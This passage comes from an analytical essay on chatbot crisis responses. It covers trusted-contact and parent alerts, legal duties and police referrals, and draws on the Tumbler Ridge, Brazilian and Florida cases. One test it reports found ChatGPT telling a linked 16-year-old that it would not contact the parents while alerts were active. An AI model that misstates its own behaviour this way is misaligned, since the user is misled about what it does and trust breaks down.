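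The comparison leaves out people who were never flagged. If a policy of calling the police makes many users hide their suicidal thoughts, it can do more harm than good even when the comparison favors each visit. A company would have to estimate the harm from this concealment separately, and nobody has measured it.

The rule also requires a probability for each person, not just an average. A 12.5% positive predictive value could mean that every flagged user has a one in eight chance of being at risk, or that a few are almost certainly at risk and the rest almost certainly fine. In the second case, a company could act firmly for the few and leave the others alone. But the individual probabilities are reliable enough for this only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 60 of every 100 people given a 60% probability are at risk. Seyedsalehi and Fazel point out that research on suicide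 prediction has almost entirely neglected calibration.

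## Alerting a person the user has chosen, or a parent

If a chatbot company wanted to tell the sister that her brother was in trouble, it would need her contact details and some reason to believe that he would want her told. OpenAI's Trusted Contact lets adults supply both in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
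2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature does nothing until they do.
3. If an automated system later detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
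4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a possible serious concern, the contact receives a short alert by email, text message or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice. It includes no transcript or other details of the chat.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user always receives the warning in step 3 before any conversation goes to human review under this feature or the contact receives an alert. The company also stresses that the feature is not an emergency service. A contact who is asleep may not see an alert until morning.

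### How users find out about it

In September 2026, journalists tested how easily people could find the feature. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter, an editor and several other ChatGPT users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during setup. When the colleague asked about it directly in voice mode, ChatGPT first suggested that the colleague was thinking of another app.

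This was an informal test by a handful of people, and OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode. The company said that in text chats, ChatGPT may suggest that a user who seems suicidal and very distressed add a trusted contact. That is late, because the user still has to choose someone, enter their details and wait for them to accept. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that, ideally, all users would be offered the feature before any emergency.

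OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no numbers. It does not seem to have published how many alerts it has sent, how many were false alarms or what happened to the users afterwards.

In focus groups held by Ursula Whiteside's organization, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. They came from the organization's peer support groups and had already accepted help from others, so they may be more willing than most to involve someone.

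### Alerts to parents

For users aged 13 to 17, the alert goes to a parent or guardian. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either the parent or the teen can invite the other to link accounts, and that alerts are then on by default. OpenAI may alert parents to a serious self-harm concern, to behavior that may be associated with disordered eating, or to its deactivation of the teen's account over conversations about violence. Reviewers check the first two kinds of concern before an alert goes out. Parents do not receive transcripts.

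HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged there would be occasional false alarms but preferred to alert parents.

The tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute suggest that missed cases are the larger problem at present. Besides the new accounts that produced no alerts, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes weeks of testing on two accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent:

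| | Before ChatGPT for Teens launched | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Timing | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level message | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

It would be unfair to treat this as two detections out of 251. One alert can reasonably cover a whole evening of messages on the same subject, and some of the prompts concerned conditions that alerts don't cover. But neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and no further ones arrived as the testers continued to discuss suicide and eating disorders. A parent would not have known whether the danger was new or had passed. (The institute receives some of its money from industry, including companies whose products it tests.)

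OpenAI told Tech Times UK (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026) that linking accounts is delayed because it checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. For linked accounts, it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

The testers also found that ChatGPT said on a 16-year-old's linked account that it would not contact parents, even though alerts were switched on. A teenager who believes this may disclose more than they otherwise would, and may stop trusting the chatbot if their parents then receive an alert.

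### Crisis lines and other channels

In a live transfer, the chatbot connects the user to a trained counselor by phone or chat instead of displaying a number for the user to call. The user doesn't need to have someone to name as a contact, and no relative needs to know. The transfer also happens while the user is still in the conversation. In the study of the wellness chatbot Sona, clinicians who tried to contact people after an alert reached only 73 of 172.

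Many people don't want to be transferred to a human immediately. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, respondents ranked possible replies to a hypothetical disclosure of suicidal thoughts. 21.8% ranked an immediate connection to a human first, and 24.8% ranked it last. Crisis lines would also need enough staff. If a tenth of the 1.35 million ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal planning in a given week accepted a transfer, crisis lines would have to handle 135,000 more conversations a week.

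Most developers' published policies cover responding to the user but not alerting anyone else. *AI and Suicide Prevention* compared these policies as of February 2026 and found that most companies offer crisis resources, as Anthropic does with its banner. It found no mention of the subject in the terms of use of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

Smaller services sometimes do more. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that in its tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. *Relic and Gumi* (2026) describes a pilot in which a companion chatbot would message both the researcher and an emergency contact the participant had named. The paper says any larger study would need an independently reviewed plan, including what to do if the alert system itself fails. Contacting a parent or a named person is easier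 when a service has few users and all of them signed up expecting it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Under New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, operators must similarly make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and must refer the user to a crisis service.

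Neither law requires a company to alert a relative or to respond to psychosis or mania. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These reports will show how often companies displayed a hotline, but not whether anyone called it or how many of the users who saw it were in danger.

More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills across 37 states, though not all of them deal with crises. For example, it lists Michigan's SB 760, which had passed one chamber, as covering age checks and humanlike behavior but not detecting harm to users.

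An alert to a trusted contact therefore goes beyond what the California and New York laws demand, and a company that sends one needs a justification of its own. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. A person who is well can consent to an alert that goes out when they are unwell.
2. The trigger is accurate enough.
3. The contact will help.
4. Gentler steps would not be enough.

### Consenting in advance

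Psychiatry has long experience with the first premise. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well writes down which treatments they would accept or refuse in a future crisis, and can name someone to make decisions for them. Some people also ask clinicians to overrule any objections they later make to treatment. This is called a Ulysses clause, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

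The argument for following such a directive is that the person who wrote it knew what their episodes were like and could weigh them against the rest of their life. A woman who has been manic three times may know that in another episode she will feel wonderful and refuse all help, then regret it for years afterwards. The main objection is that a person who is ill can still change their mind for good reasons, and not because of the illness.

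Clinicians usually handle this by asking whether the person still has capacity, meaning the ability to understand and weigh the decision. Someone who has capacity can generally cancel a directive, but US states differ on whether someone who has lost it can.

A user who turns on Trusted Contact agrees only to a short message to someone they picked. That is much less than agreeing to hospital treatment in a directive, so brief consent in a settings menu may be sufficient. But handling withdrawal of consent is harder for a chatbot company, because nobody there can assess a user's capacity to make the decision. Many suicidal people still have that capacity, and a reviewer reading a chat can't examine those who may not.

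According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, a user can remove the contact in settings at any time, and the contact then receives a brief notice. Since ChatGPT warns users before it alerts anyone, a person in crisis could remove the contact during the reviewers' assessment. It is unclear whether this would stop the alert. Even if it did, the contact might well call the user after receiving the removal notice.

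A company could instead wait a day before removing a contact if it has just flagged a conversation. The delay would keep a user from undoing, on one bad night, a decision they made while well, but it would also keep the contact in place for a user who has just realized that the contact is dangerous. Immediate removal therefore seems the better default, and users could choose a delay when they enroll.

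The contact has to consent too, and can later withdraw. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* warns that withdrawing after accepting can take up to a week. Until then, an alert could still go to someone who no longer feels able to respond.

In October 2014, the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter users. Anyone who signed up received an email when an account they followed posted a phrase that might indicate distress. The people who wrote the posts had not agreed to this and did not know who was receiving the emails.

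The posts were already public, but critics argued that a stalker or bully could use the app to learn when someone was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after just over a week. Both the app and Trusted Contact alert another person to someone's distress, but with Trusted Contact the user chooses that person.

### Accuracy, and whether the contact will help

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the second premise, because the company has not published error rates for these alerts. The premise may be easier to satisfy than the false-alarm figures for all users suggest, because the people who enroll probably include many who have been suicidal before. If enrolled users are ten times as likely as the average user to be at risk, about 59% of the flags from the detector in the earlier example would be correct, instead of 12.5%, even before human review.

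An alert can also help families understand a change they have already noticed. If a message had mentioned suicide, more of the women in the German interviews might have seen a man's sudden calm as a warning sign.

Relatives would still depend on what the person told them. OpenAI's sample alert says that the person discussed suicide in a way that "may indicate a serious safety concern" and that the system may have misread the conversation. The contact doesn't learn whether the person mentioned a plan or a date. If an alert had led Sophie Rottenberg's parents to ask her about suicide in November, she might have reassured them as she did in December. More detail would help a contact judge such an answer, but fewer people might enroll if they knew that a relative would see what they had written.

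Some contacts will make things worse. Suppose a woman's partner reads her phone and controls whom she sees. He may have told her to name him as her contact, or she may have named him before the abuse began. He would learn from an alert that she has talked about suicide, and he could use that against her in a custody dispute or to persuade her friends that she is unstable. If she removes him, he gets a notice about that too.

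Removing the contact without notifying them would be safer for her, although other users' contacts would then not know they had lost the role. The chatbot could also ask from time to time whether the contact is still the right person. Human review should help if reviewers know who the contact is and are allowed to withhold an alert when the user describes that person as the danger.

A teenager usually can't choose an adult other than a parent to receive alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests included a character named Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. In one test message, the user warned that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the lack of alerts as a system failure. For most families it would be, but alerting Amara's father could have been more dangerous for her than sending no alert.

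Amara could unlink the accounts, but OpenAI would notify her parent. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, and the company's explanation of parental controls includes no rule for cases where that person is the threat. A second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, would help some teenagers. In a case like hers, the reviewers would need a way to contact child protection services instead of her home.

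### People the feature does not reach

Trusted Contact can't help someone who has nobody to name. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 16.3% of respondents said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of this group reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Some of them may have friends or relatives they choose not to tell. For those who have nobody, a live transfer or a peer support group is a more realistic way to reach a person.

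Others have someone to name but would never sign up for alerts. Respondents' most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was that they didn't want to burden or worry anyone (62.4%). Some (21.3%) feared what would happen if they told a professional. One worried that a hospital stay would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care. Respondents with suicidal thoughts were also less inclined than the others to prefer crisis resources or a human connection over continuing the conversation, and those with two or more risk markers were the least inclined. These answers were about an imagined situation, but they suggest that the people who most need an alert may be among the least likely to sign up for one.

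Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, similarly told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe others would be better off without them. She doubted that a chatbot could help them overcome this belief, and said it cannot replace the process by which a trained clinician helps someone decide whom to name.

In a randomized trial published in 2006, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues offered people with severe mental illness a session with a trained facilitator to prepare a psychiatric advance directive. About 61% of them completed one, compared with 3% of those who received only written information and a referral. So some people who seem unwilling to plan ahead may just need someone to go through it with them. A menu item in ChatGPT's settings is closer to the written information than to the session with a facilitator.

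Gentler steps matter most for people who won't enroll, because a chatbot can offer them nothing else. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that a stock referral to a hotline can feel like a rejection and discourage someone from seeking help again. They want chatbots to act more like teachers or religious leaders trained in suicide prevention, who ask directly about risk, stay in the conversation and work out a next step with the person. For example, a chatbot could let the user practice a call to a crisis line. The paper doesn't report a trial, and several of its contributors work for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot.

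*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* provides some evidence for this approach. Respondents whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. The suggestion may have prompted them to do so, or chatbots may have made it more often to people who had someone to turn to.

ChatGPT may now check on teenagers' safety less often. The Youth AI Safety Institute sent it the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. When a prompt called for a crisis resource, almost every reply before the launch contained a question, often a check on the user's safety. Only 13% did afterwards. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may also have changed between the two tests, so the new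 teen settings may not be the cause.

The fourth premise is plausible for some people but has not been tested for most. Rottenberg received gentle suggestions for months and still told nobody how serious her thoughts were. OpenAI has not published how often users contact someone themselves after the warning in step 3, a figure that would show how many alerts are unnecessary.

### Psychosis and mania

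Advance consent would be most useful to people who stop recognizing that they are ill. Someone who is suicidal may still recognize that they need help and ask for it. But a man in a manic episode who feels better than ever sees no reason to call his sister, so his earlier consent to alert her may be his only request for help.

Trusted Contact does not cover this. The announcement in May gave self-harm as the trigger, and the help pages now mention only suicide. In early August, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed only self-harm and bans for violence as reasons to alert parents. By late October the company had added disordered eating, but it had not added psychosis or mania for either teenagers or adults. So even if the brother had named his sister in the spring, she would probably hear nothing, just as his chats would probably not lead to a safety summary.

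Gentler responses to these conditions also seem to have become less common. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, the share of ChatGPT's replies to the test teenager that named a hotline fell from 25% to zero on prompts about mania that called for a crisis resource, and from 64% to 32% on such prompts about psychosis.

Adding these conditions calls for caution because researchers have not measured how well current models detect them in real conversations. An eccentric theory is also a weaker reason to call someone's family than a suicide plan. An alert could also make a persecutory delusion worse. For example, a man who believes the government is watching him would learn that a company had been reading his messages and had reported him to his sister.

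A company could reduce both problems by letting users write their own triggers. While he is well, the brother might ask ChatGPT to tell his sister if he starts sending long messages at four in the morning and says he no longer needs sleep. This would resemble the lists of early warning signs that many patients prepare with their clinicians. He would have consented to alerts about those signs, and the system would have to recognize only a pattern he had described. However, the system would need a record of his usual habits, which would reduce his privacy. The approach would also work only for people who have had an episode before and know how theirs begin. No one seems to have tested it with a chatbot.

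## Reporting a user to police or emergency services without consent

A police referral is a company's decision to report a user to law enforcement on its own initiative. Unlike an alert to a trusted contact the user has named, it happens without the user's prior agreement, so the danger has to justify it. A referral is easiest to justify when someone else is in danger, because the user can't accept a risk on a victim's behalf.

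### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people, five of them students, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned one of the attacker's ChatGPT accounts in June 2025 and had not told the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

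In the letter, OpenAI says it has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. It says it would refer the same account under the new criteria. OpenAI wrote the letter 16 days after the attack but said it had begun working on the criteria with outside experts several months earlier, so part of the change probably came before the attack. In April, chief executive Sam Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

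### What the reviewers could have known

In June 2025 the reviewers had the flagged account's contents up to that point. They didn't know that an attack would follow. They also didn't know about a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

*OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reports that an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones found the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. To judge the June decision fairly, one would need to know which of those messages had been sent by then and which the reviewers read.

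Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to forget the other accounts that looked similar, because after an attack the public sees only the attacker's. As an invented example, suppose that one in 5,000 accounts flagged for violent talk belongs to a future attacker, and that reviewers would refer 80% of future attackers and 2% of everyone else. They would make about 126 referrals for each attacker they found.

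British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders declined. OpenAI's letter mentions no such disagreement, and no court has tested the allegation. If it is true, the reviewers recognized the danger at the time, not just in hindsight, and the company's failure was rejecting their recommendation.

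The word "imminent" in the old threshold was a separate problem. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it might have judged it not imminent. Such a rule excludes danger that builds slowly, as escalating risk usually does.

It is also unclear what a referral would have changed. Local police had already been to the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. OpenAI could have told the police that the attacker was also writing about violence. They might then have seen the earlier visits differently, or just made another visit that ended the same way.

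### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI said in its October 30, 2026 post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post omits which countries were involved, how many cases led to arrests or charges, and how the total compares with earlier quarters. The post also gives no error rate.

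Two hundred referrals in 13 weeks is about 15 a week, or one for every 58 million users if ChatGPT still has around 900 million weekly users. OpenAI therefore refers only a tiny share of the people its systems could flag, but a large share of those referrals could still be mistakes.

OpenAI says in the post that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. As evidence, it linked to two news reports, one about a man in Brazil and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The claim is hard to verify even with access to every case, because a referral that prevents an attack and a false alarm can both end with no attack.

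The Brazilian man, a 36-year-old farmer, exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which republished a BBC report. Police say he planned to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then take his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's government. The state police received the information in mid-June and arrested him three days later because it suggested he meant to kill the boy by June 20.

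Police had found unidentified substances and signs of a possible suicide plan. They were still waiting for forensic results and trying to establish whether the man had taken any steps toward the killing, although a police official said officers had confirmed everything the company reported. The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot.

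He spent 54 days in custody and had not been charged by the time of the report. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release on August 13 to delays in the investigation, so the release doesn't show that the police had cleared him. He has to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and it did not explain why when the BBC asked. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that the whole exchange is needed to see whether the chatbot steered the conversation. The gap is serious because a chatbot's replies can strongly influence what a user writes next. For example, a message that looks like a plan on its own may have been an answer to a question in a story.

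The Florida case is stronger evidence that a referral can be right. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* probably describes the case that OpenAI linked to. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and he recorded the places she often went. After OpenAI reported him, he was arrested and later received eight years' probation. The threat and the record of her movements don't prove that he would have killed her, but few people would want a company to withhold them.

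Two cases that a company picked to illustrate its success can't show how its referrals usually turn out. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing specific figures.

### The duty to protect

Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn the police depends partly on a case that began in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student in California, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, who was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police. They questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He stopped going to therapy. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her about two months later.

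In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, this can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The psychologist in this case had told the police, which makes it an early example of a police referral that failed to protect the victim.

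The duty has three main conditions, and a chatbot company doesn't clearly meet all of them:

| Condition | Tarasoff | Tumbler Ridge | Brazilian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional relationship | Psychologist and patient | Company and user | Company and user |
| Foreseeable danger | Patient stated his intention | Disputed | Police say yes, the defense says no |
| Identifiable victim | Yes | Not publicly established | The man's son |

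The professional relationship is the hardest condition to meet. The law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from one another. Therapists are an exception because they examine and treat the patient. OpenAI does neither for its users, and a reviewer may spend only minutes on a conversation. But the company can see messages that no therapist would, it can cut off the user's access, and its reviewers read flagged conversations to assess danger. A court could decide that this is enough, but that would extend the duty well beyond therapy.

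Foreseeability is hard to judge because there is no established professional standard for reading chat logs. Courts can judge a therapist against other therapists, but the only benchmark for OpenAI's reviewers is the company's own criteria. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today does not settle whether its 2025 decision was negligent, and US courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

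A California court ruled in 1980 that officials had no duty to warn when a young offender threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood. State law now limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's current criteria are broader, since they allow a referral even when the user names no target. A company can reasonably report more than the law requires, but it can't cite *Tarasoff* as the reason for those additional reports.

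Some evidence also suggests that such duties can backfire. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared US states before and after they adopted laws requiring therapists to warn, and estimated that the laws increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped disclosing violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because homicide rates differ between states and change over time for many other reasons, but it is one of the few attempts to measure whether mandatory warnings save lives.

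### The lawsuits and proposed laws

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California on September 21, 2026. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. Victims' families and others had filed seven in April and thirty on September 2. (Sharma researched the analysis using Claude, made by a competitor of OpenAI.) By then OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*.

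The province wants to recover public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. Its first claim relies on *Tarasoff*. Another, negligent undertaking, does not require a professional relationship. Here the province argues that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. If this claim succeeds, it could discourage companies from looking for threats, because a company that never looked would have undertaken nothing and might be safer from lawsuits.

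As of September 22, OpenAI had not responded to the substance of any Tumbler Ridge case. It said it would respond in the appropriate forum, which it considers to be British Columbia. The first rulings may therefore address where the cases should be heard rather than whether a duty exists.

British Columbia's attorney general has also written to Canada's federal ministers to propose changes to the Criminal Code that would allow a human to be held accountable for what an AI does. A reporting law would instead specify when a company has to contact the police.

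The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but lawyers disagree about whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. US and Canadian privacy laws allow companies to disclose information in some life-threatening emergencies but generally leave the decision to the company.

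US companies must report child sexual abuse material that they find. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times its recent rate of referrals to law enforcement over violence. This kind of reporting is a poor model for reporting threats, because an abusive image is illegal whatever the user meant by it, while the same violent sentence can be a threat, a joke or a line from a novel.

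A law that punishes companies for missing a threat but not for false alarms would push them to report anything doubtful. Mandatory reporting can lead to arrests like that of the 13-year-old in Tennessee over a joke. A safer law would require companies to report only specific and credible threats, and would protect a company that carefully decided not to report.

### Danger to oneself

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) doesn't repeat this, but it describes police referrals only for harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it lists crisis resources, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones, and advice to seek emergency help. OpenAI therefore still seems not to refer adults to the police if they are a danger only to themselves, although it no longer appears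 to state this as a rule.

Teenagers may be an exception. In September 2025, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, and if it couldn't and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

The law also treats danger to others differently from danger to oneself. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend the duty to warn from *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist whose patient had died by suicide. The court thought confidentiality should give way when there is a risk of violence to others, but not when the danger is only to the patient.

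Risk to self and risk to others can be hard to separate in practice. The Brazilian farmer allegedly planned to kill both his son and himself, and a suicidal person driving with children in the car also endangers them. In such cases the risk to others can justify a referral, but responders also need to know that the user is suicidal.

### What happens when someone sends help anyway

Crisis lines have faced this decision for decades. The US 988 line lets counselors send emergency services without a caller's consent when they believe the caller is at imminent risk and nothing less intrusive will work. The line says that fewer than 2% of its contacts involve emergency services, with or without consent.

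Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the line's predecessor in which counselors had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. Counselors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in 76.4% of the calls and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%; both happened in a few calls. The researchers did not follow up with the callers, so the study can't show which approach saved more lives. Trans Lifeline, a support line run by and for transgender people, doesn't send emergency services without consent, partly because its callers may fear the police.

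Non-consensual rescue is likely to go wrong more often when it starts from a chat log than from a call. A counselor on a call can ask questions, hear the caller's voice and change course when the caller becomes frightened, but an employee at a chatbot company who reads the log an hour later cannot.

A closer comparison is Facebook, which in 2017 expanded a system that scanned posts and live videos for signs of suicide risk. Employees reviewed the flags and could contact local emergency services. By late 2018, Facebook said the system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. The New York Times obtained police reports on several of these cases. In some, officers found a person in immediate danger. In another, a woman said she was not thinking of suicide, but the police still had her go to a hospital for an evaluation.

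Facebook never published how many of the 3,500 were actually at risk, how many were hospitalized against their will, or how many were hurt, though outside researchers asked for such data at the time. Eight years later, OpenAI's count of referrals omits the same information.

In the worst case, police kill the person they were sent to help. About one in five people in The Washington Post's database of fatal shootings by US police had signs of mental illness. In April 2025, officers in Florida killed a 35-year-old man with a history of serious mental illness who had developed delusions about ChatGPT. He was armed and ran toward them. His father had called the police, told them that his son was ill and asked them to bring non-lethal weapons. A warning from someone who knew the man so well did not prevent his death, so a short report from a company probably couldn't have either.

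Involuntary hospitalization can also do harm. *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), by Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy, uses differences in how readily doctors in a Pennsylvania county commit patients to estimate the effect of hospitalization on people whom some doctors would have hospitalized and others would have sent home. For these people, hospitalization nearly doubled both the risk of dying by suicide or overdose and the chance of being charged with a violent crime over the next three months. The result doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would have hospitalized. But people reported on the basis of a chat log will often be borderline cases, so the result is a strong reason not to assume that hospitalizing them is harmless.

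Forced treatment also affects what people disclose later. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 young people who had been hospitalized involuntarily. Many said they trusted clinicians less afterwards, and some had since kept suicidal feelings to themselves. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they are consistent with the fear of hospitals that patients in Glasgow and Melbourne described.

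Sending police to someone with psychosis also risks reinforcing their delusions. If police came to the door of the brother in the example, he would have good evidence for his belief that the government is after him. Particle News' *fbi flag of chatgpt threat leads to raid arrest in strasbourg* describes a possible case. A French tactical unit arrested a 37-year-old man in April 2026 after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted the French authorities, though it is unclear how it learned of the conversation. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case. The man, who had a psychiatric history, was then hospitalized involuntarily. He may well have needed treatment, but it is frightening for treatment to start with an armed raid.

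### The argument for referral, premise by premise

The best argument for referring a user who threatens others has four premises:

1. The conversation is good evidence of a real danger.
2. The police don't already know what the company knows.
3. The police can reduce the danger.
4. This does more good than the harm to people who are wrongly reported and to users who stop confiding in the chatbot.

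The first premise has some support. In a 2018 FBI study of 63 people who had carried out shootings in public places, 56% had revealed their intention to someone beforehand. But the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many people say similar things and never hurt anyone. The premise is much more convincing when a user names a victim, sets a date and takes practical steps, as the man in Florida did. When a user is only preoccupied with violence, the conversation is weak evidence, and Fernandes warns that anyone could then be investigated because of how an AI interpreted their words.

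The second premise is often true, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. At Tumbler Ridge it was only partly true. Even so, information about violent plans can help police who know only that a person is unwell, so prior police contact is not a good reason to withhold a report.

The third premise depends on what the police can legally do. They can warn a potential victim, check for weapons and talk to the family. They usually can't detain someone for thoughts alone, and under Brazilian law a criminal attempt generally begins only when the person starts to carry out the crime. In the Tarasoff case, the police talked to Poddar and left. A referral is most likely to help if it reaches not only patrol officers but also people trained to assess threats over weeks.

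Opponents put most weight on the fourth premise. A wrongly reported user may lose weeks of freedom, as the Brazilian farmer did if he is innocent. Others may stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can talk them out of violence. Supporters of reporting reply that a murdered child is a far greater loss than a mistaken police visit, so a company should accept some false alarms to prevent a murder. That argument is convincing for a few hundred careful referrals, but less so as the number rises, because the additional cases are usually weaker and the fear of being reported spreads to everyone.

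The argument fails more often when users are a danger to themselves. The company would be overriding the consent of the person in danger, and it can still ask them what would help. Other options include a live transfer to a counselor or a trusted contact. A police visit may also harm the person it is meant to protect, so justifying one requires more certainty. Emergency help without consent is therefore most defensible when a user has already begun to harm themselves and refuses to call for help or can no longer do so. There may then be no time for anything else, and the main need is an ambulance.

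Some people would rule out referrals entirely, arguing that private conversations should be as free from surveillance as a diary. A former OpenAI employee made a similar comparison, telling the Pulitzer Center that the job used to feel like reading people's diaries. But once an employee has read that a man intends to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, keeping quiet won't restore his privacy, and it leaves her in danger. The privacy objection is a better argument for reading fewer conversations.

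### Comparing the safeguards

A high threshold prevents the most false alarms, but it can measure either how likely violence is ("credible") or how soon it will happen ("imminent"). A company could require strong evidence of danger and still refer a case in which the danger is months away, sending it to a threat assessment team instead of emergency dispatchers. This would have avoided the difficulty with "imminent" at Tumbler Ridge without lowering the standard of evidence.

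OpenAI is also adding a milder measure than a referral. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending the chat can stop the chatbot from feeding a fixation, and doing so by mistake does the user little harm. But the chatbot then can't calm the person down, and they can continue with another chatbot or a new account. OpenAI also can no longer follow the conversation, just as it has become concerned.

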